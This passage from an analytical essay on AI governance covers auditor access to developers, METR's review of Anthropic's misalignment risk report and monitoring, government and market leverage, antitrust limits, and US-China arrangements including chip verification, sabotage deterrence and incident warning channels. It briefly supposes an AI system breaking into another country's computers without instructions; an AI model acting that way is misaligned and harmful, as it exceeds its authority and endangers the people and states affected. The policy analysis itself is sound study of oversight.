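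The companies also choose the auditors. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and an auditor with only a customer's access to a model may miss problems inside it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a proposal for public auditors with security clearances to examine the most critical risks, with access to a model's inner workings. Public auditors do not depend on developers for fees, although they may face political pressure.

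METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has had unusual access to Anthropic. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

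In November METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models. The timing does not show that METR's findings caused the announcement.

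METR can therefore find faults and publish criticism of a company that gave it access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that its release could help other developers move faster. Rivals cannot respond to a breach they cannot see, so keeping a company's methods secret also weakens enforcement. An auditor could publish its verdict without the evidence, but rivals would then have to trust the auditor.

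At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research would continue, and the company would not generally release new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

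Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. The estimate comes from a model and is uncertain, but it suggests that one company's restraint achieves little while it and its rivals continue their research. The delay was neither a sanction nor a response to one, and no other company had promised to do the same.

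### Parties in a position more like the host's

The US government can impose a much larger loss than a rival can. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

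Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an executive order that let the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that participation would be voluntary. A company might still find it hard to refuse an agency that can block its product. The June episode shows that the government can act quickly, not that developers lose access when they break safety commitments. For the threat of withdrawal to enforce those commitments, developers would need to know in advance which conduct leads to it.

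The rules for these reviews are not public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a voluntary framework that came out of an August White House meeting with the leading companies. A month later, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Secret rules may protect sensitive information, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell a safety measure from favouritism. A government may also be reluctant to slow its own developers because it wants them to stay ahead of foreign ones.

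Cloud companies could punish a developer by cutting off the computing it needs every day. Amazon would lose Anthropic's minimum payments if it did this, but it would lose less when chips are scarce and other customers are waiting. A cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses, but not necessarily whether the customer has tested its models. It would also need a contract that allowed it to cut the customer off. Because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell competing models, a developer could reasonably suspect their motives.

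Large customers can often leave more easily, and they save money when they drop a model that works badly. But they have less reason to drop a useful model that mainly endangers other people. The comparison with legumes fails here, because a plant punishes a lack of nitrogen, which harms the plant itself. Customers would protect the public only if they also bore some of the public's losses, or if they made independent safety tests a condition of buying. A government department could require such tests in its own contracts.

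Insurers save money by avoiding bad risks, so in principle they could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. This works best for frequent, moderate losses, because insurers can learn from past claims. For a new kind of catastrophe, they have few such claims, and the damage could exceed what they could pay. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A general exclusion would not punish carelessness, because it treats careful and careless developers alike.

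These parties could cover for one another's weaknesses. An independent auditor could examine the developer, and customers, insurers and cloud companies could agree in their contracts to respond to its findings. None of them would have to inspect a model itself, and each would already have something to withhold. (This arrangement is an inference from the comparison.)

### What competition law allows

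Competitors in the United States may not make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A single developer can usually delay its own model or refuse to share research with a rival. The legal risk rises when several developers agree to do either, because customers may lose a choice that competition would have given them.

Good intentions do not fully protect an agreement between competitors from competition law. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument and said that competition law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. An agreement among developers to release models more slowly could face the same objection, even if every participant sincerely feared an accident.

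Sharing technical information about threats is much safer legally. In 2014 the US competition authorities said properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns. Common testing standards can also be lawful if they are open, have a technical basis and are not used to share prices or product plans. Courts would generally weigh the standards' benefits against their effect on competition.

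Punishing a rival is harder to justify than setting a standard. Courts may treat a joint refusal to deal with a competitor as an illegal boycott, particularly if the group controls something the competitor needs. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that expelling a member from a buyers' cooperative is not always automatically illegal, so a safety group could have some room to remove members. Its case would be stronger if it had published rules, an independent investigator and a right of appeal. These would also reduce the false accusations that weaken deterrence.

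European law can permit an agreement between competitors if it brings improvements that also benefit consumers, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition. Developers might meet those conditions more easily by agreeing on a minimum test than by agreeing on a release date.

Governments can give developers that cooperate more protection from competition claims. In the United States, the Defense Production Act allows officials to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow the rules can cite the Act if they face such claims. The attorney general has to find that the same purpose could not reasonably be achieved with less harm to competition. Such an agreement could let developers coordinate a pause that they could not safely arrange without the government, but it would bind only those that chose to join.

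## Can rival states take either route?

A government can permit or order its own developers to cooperate, but no higher authority can do this for governments. The United States and China are home to nearly all the leading AI developers, and any agreement between them will last only as long as both want to keep it. Shared descent gives states no stake in one another's success, and alliances help each side build a bloc against the other. The two countries do need each other's chips, minerals and researchers, but each has used the other's dependence to threaten it and is spending heavily to reduce its own. Their agreements on AI in autumn 2026 left both free to act alone.

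### Shared descent and alliances

North and South Korea share ancestry and a language, but they have been enemies since 1948. For a state, the nearest equivalents of fitness are survival, wealth and influence, and neither Korean government gains any of these when the other prospers. A shared language may help governments understand each other, but it doesn't give them the same interests.

Alliances can give governments a real stake in each other. American forces in the Pacific are safer if Japan is strong, so the US government has reason to put some value on Japan's gains, as a company does on a rival's profits when its profit weight, λ, is above 0. Between enemies the equivalent of λ may be negative, because each sees the other's strength as a danger. (Applying λ to states is an inference, but political scientists have long discussed the same problem under the name of relative gains.)

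A government then accepts a deal when

its own gain + λ × the other side's gain > 0

Suppose λ is −0.3 and a deal would bring the first government a gain of 3 (invented figures). If its rival also gains 3, the deal is worth 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 to the first government, which accepts. If its rival gains 12, the deal is worth 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, and the first government refuses even though both would be better off. If it then joins an alliance against its rival and λ falls to −0.5, it will accept a gain of 3 only when its rival gains less than 6, whereas before the limit was 10.

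An alliance can therefore bring its members closer together while making agreement with a rival harder. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. That December the United States launched Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the AI supply chain and includes Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore. Neither country has joined the other's group.

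### What the two countries need from each other

China still wants American chips, though less than it did. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in November was Nvidia's H200, which is not Nvidia's best. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was building up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

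China's chip industry needs foreign machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines, but China buys many of its older machines. In January 2026 ASML expected about 20 per cent of that year's sales to come from China, down from about a third in 2025. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, although it had not yet made a working chip. Reuters also reported that China was making chipmakers buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

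The United States depends on China for rare earths, the metals used in many magnets and motors. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. It restricted exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In September 2026 the two governments were still discussing how to return shipments to "appropriate levels" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years.

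American laboratories also rely on researchers from China. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Both governments have since changed their visa rules in ways that could reduce the number of Chinese researchers who move to America. In autumn 2025 the United States imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for its main skilled-worker visa, and China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers.

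Open-weight models also connect the two industries. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service. Such reliance creates little lasting dependence, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer stops releasing new ones. OpenAI and Nvidia also publish open models, so American companies have domestic alternatives.

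The two countries therefore have complementary abilities, which is the first of the three requirements for a merger of unrelated partners. They are much further from mutual dependence. Losing all this trade would be very expensive for both, but both would survive, and neither would have to replace everything at once. The United States can also get some of what it needs from allies, including chips from Taiwan and lithography machines from the Netherlands.

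### The November 2026 rule on remote access

American export controls originally covered the shipment of chips. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced Nvidia chip could rent one over the internet from a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap with a new rule that it said would bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

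According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires data centres anywhere to have a licence for advanced chips they use to provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or any other country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone there might pass them on. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt from this second requirement if the seller reports the transaction. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

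Singapore's place on the list suggests that an alliance can bind its members only loosely. The American government had invited Singapore into Pax Silica less than a year before, but did not trust that chips sent to the country would stay there.

The first reports suggest that the rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, normally brings out a major release every six months. It expects the interval to reach twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But the government could still grant some licences, so the loss may not be complete.

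Computing power was already scarce in China. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, cites November reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had cut off long conversations and limited daily use for non-paying users. Chinese models had come within as little as 3 per cent of American ones in September, but The Business Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen* (2026) cites a forecast that the gap will grow.

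The rule may also make China try harder to do without American technology. The American government is in effect shutting out a customer that was already looking for a replacement. If Chinese chipmakers really are many years behind, the controls could buy the United States a long advantage. When that advantage ends, it will have lost most of its influence over how China obtains computing power. (This is an inference, and it depends on how quickly the Chinese industry catches up.)

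### Does dependence restrain conflict?

In *The Great Illusion*, the British writer Norman Angell argued before the First World War that conquest was no longer profitable, because modern economies depended on one another too closely. Later scholars developed this into the view that trade restrains conflict by giving both sides something to lose. In 2019, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman made the opposing argument, which they called "weaponized interdependence". They pointed out that trade and finance often pass through a few central points, and that a government that controls one can spy on its rivals or cut them off.

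The political scientist Dale Copeland offers a way to combine the two views. He argues that dependence restrains a state that expects trade to continue, but can push a state towards war if it expects to lose that trade anyway. Let T be the value of future trade that a conflict would destroy, q the chance that this trade would continue if there were peace, and G the gain from conflict. The state holds back when

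q × T > G

If T is 10 and G is 4 (invented figures), restraint is the better choice as long as q is above 40 per cent. A state that thinks its partner will probably cut it off has less to lose. Japan, which imported most of its oil from the United States, attacked Pearl Harbor within five months of an American oil embargo in 1941.

The trade dispute between the United States and China fits both views. The United States raised tariffs in 2025 and China restricted rare earths, each using the other's dependence as a weapon. Each then found that the other could hurt it, and they agreed to a truce. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China was to drop its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, and the United States was to cut some tariffs by 10 percentage points and keep others suspended for a year. The Heritage Foundation (2026) observed that both sides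 gave priority to keeping this fragile truce when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and that they announced no new export controls. In the autumn they extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

Dependence therefore seems to have limited the dispute through fear of retaliation, but it did not stop the United States from tightening its chip controls. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a friendly meeting that left the dispute over chips unresolved. If both countries continue to reduce their dependence on each other, each will have less to fear from retaliation and less reason to keep the truce.

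The US and Chinese governments are both spending money to regain the ability to do without each other, which the mitochondrion and its host lost. Bessent has said that the United States wants to "de-risk", not end all trade with China.

### Proposals for a joint project

Some researchers have proposed going much further, with a single international project that would develop advanced AI for all its members. The boldest version is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work elsewhere and share the benefits of what MAGIC develops.

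Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested the satellite organisation Intelsat as a model that the United States might accept more easily. Countries that joined Intelsat in the 1960s and 1970s owned shares roughly in proportion to how much they used it. The United States led it and at first held about 61 per cent of the shares. Members also agreed not to set up rival systems that would do it serious economic harm. Intelsat worked well for decades, but the Soviet Union stayed out and started a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. An AI project on this model could unite the American bloc but leave China to build its own.

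Two scientific projects are also common models. CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools money and staff from its members, which remain free to do their own physics. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, comes closer to an egalitarian merger because its members make different parts of the machine. They include the United States, China and Russia, and Russia continued to supply parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But ITER is decades from producing commercial power, so its members have little to gain by taking the technology and leaving, while members of an advanced AI project might have a great deal to gain.

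Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace" leaves AI development under national control. Member states would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI with one another, and keep advanced chips from states that could undermine these rules.

The table compares the four models. The last two columns are partly inferred from the proposals and the history of the organisations they copy.

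| Model | What each party would give up | What would discourage it from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | All advanced AI work outside the joint laboratory | Loss of access to the laboratory's systems, and the other members' ban on rival work |
| Intelsat | Money, and some freedom to run a rival project | Loss of its share of the profits and of cheap access |
| CERN or ITER | Money, staff or components, but not its own laboratories | Loss of access, and under ITER's rules, payments that continue after it leaves |
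| Chips for Peace | Freedom to set its own safety rules, and part of its gains from AI | Loss of chips from other members |

None of these arrangements would bind a state as permanently as a cell binds its mitochondria, which can no longer live on their own. States can leave joint projects and rejoin them later. Spain left CERN in 1969 and returned in 1983, and the United States left the ITER project in the late 1990s and returned in 2003.

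How long it would take a former member to rebuild what it lacked is therefore crucial. Suppose a joint laboratory is worth 10 a year to one member for the next five years, or 50 in total. Alone, that member could earn 16 a year, but only after D years of rebuilding (all these figures are invented). Leaving is worth

16 × (5 − D)

so the member gains by leaving if D is less than about 1.9 years. If it could copy the model weights on its way out, D might be only a few months. To make leaving harder, the project could keep the weights where no member could copy them, or spread essential machines among several countries. The country that hosted the main data centre would still be able to seize it.

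Agreeing on the order of the first steps may be just as hard. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to put all dangerous atomic work under an international authority and to give up its bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. Whichever side leads in AI would have the same reason to wait for controls before giving up its lead. The leader may be more willing to join if the race is close, because neither side can then be sure of winning, as with evenly matched ant queens.

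### Limits that others can check

A treaty could instead let each state keep its own laboratories but limit the size or type of model they train. Each state would need to know that the others weren't cheating. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a copy of part of the model they were training, and developers would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and check that what they found matched the records.

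Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a secret training run used 1 per cent of a country's chips and the inspectors picked n chips at random, they would find at least one of those used with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 300 chips, that is about 95 per cent. But it assumes that inspectors can choose from all the country's chips, including any that the government would prefer to hide. They can count chips more easily while a few companies make nearly all of them. As China builds its own industry, outsiders will know less about how many chips it has, so the effort to end dependence could also make a treaty harder to verify. (This is an inference.)

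### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain one another without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival gain complete dominance through it. The sabotage could mean hacking the project or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to gain such dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and suggests making it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

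Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, doubt that deterrence based on threats of sabotage would be stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a government may not know how close a rival is to a dangerous AI system, or whether sabotage would set it back for long. Attacking a rival's project could also start a war. These are serious objections because deterrence between states, as between companies, depends on detection and a credible response. The threat might also encourage states to hide or protect their projects, which would make detection even harder. States give up nothing under this arrangement, but each has to trust its rival not to attack by mistake.

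### The network of safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. In November 2024, ten governments and institutions, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched a network to connect these institutes. Members have tested models together to find out why their results differ. Joint testing needs little trust, and members can leave the network whenever they like. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

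China was not among the network's founders, so the network has mainly helped countries that already cooperated. Its testing methods could also be useful to rivals, because a government can adopt a published method without joining.

### Does it help rivals to know who is ahead?

Inspections, joint tests and spying all reveal something about a rival's capabilities. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examined the effect of such information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their model resembles Armstrong and colleagues' and compares the same three levels of knowledge about capabilities.

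The main addition is what they call decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A standard formula for contests shows how a leader can still lose. If two sides perform at levels A and B, the first wins with probability

Aᵏ / (Aᵏ + Bᵏ)

where k is the decisiveness. With a 10 per cent lead in performance, the first side wins 52 per cent of the time if k is 1, 72 per cent if k is 10 and 95 per cent if k is 30. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting safety a little then brings a larger gain.

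They also found that openness about capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart in capability can take more safety precautions, because cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins, but states that learn they are close may cut safety to get ahead.

If the gap between American and Chinese models was as small as 3 per cent in September, revealing exactly who led could have made the race more dangerous. A rule that widens the gap might reduce the pressure on both sides, provided the gap is wide enough and both know about it. Both inferences come from a simplified model of the race, which leaves out the possibility that a side that falls behind might turn to sabotage. Rivals can avoid part of the problem by sharing testing methods instead of results, because a method reveals less about whose model is better.

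### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks resumed under President Trump. Teams from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi visited Washington a few days later.

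The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official statements, which are almost identical. The governments also agreed to work on crisis communications between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

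On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he added they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. The chip rule came out five days later, and BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, so Bessent's department had a part in both policies.

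In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would go further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but he did not describe how either side could check that the other was complying. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

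These agreements cost both sides very little. A warning channel is useful because a government could mistake an accident for an attack, for instance if an AI system in one country broke into computers in the other without instructions. But a government that sends a warning also has to admit that it lost control of a system. Let m be the chance that the other side takes the incident for an attack if it hears nothing, n the chance if it receives a warning, D the damage from its response, and r the cost of the admission. Sending a warning pays when

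(m − n) × D > r

Suppose D is 20, r is 2 and m is 30 per cent (invented figures). If a warning reduces the chance of a mistake to 10 per cent, it saves 4 on average, which is more than r, so it is worth sending. If the other side usually disbelieves warnings and the chance falls only to 25 per cent, the warning saves 1, which is less than r, and the government does better to stay silent.

The channel's value therefore depends on whether each side believes the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Exchanging testing methods could help officials better judge whether an accident reported by the other country was plausible.
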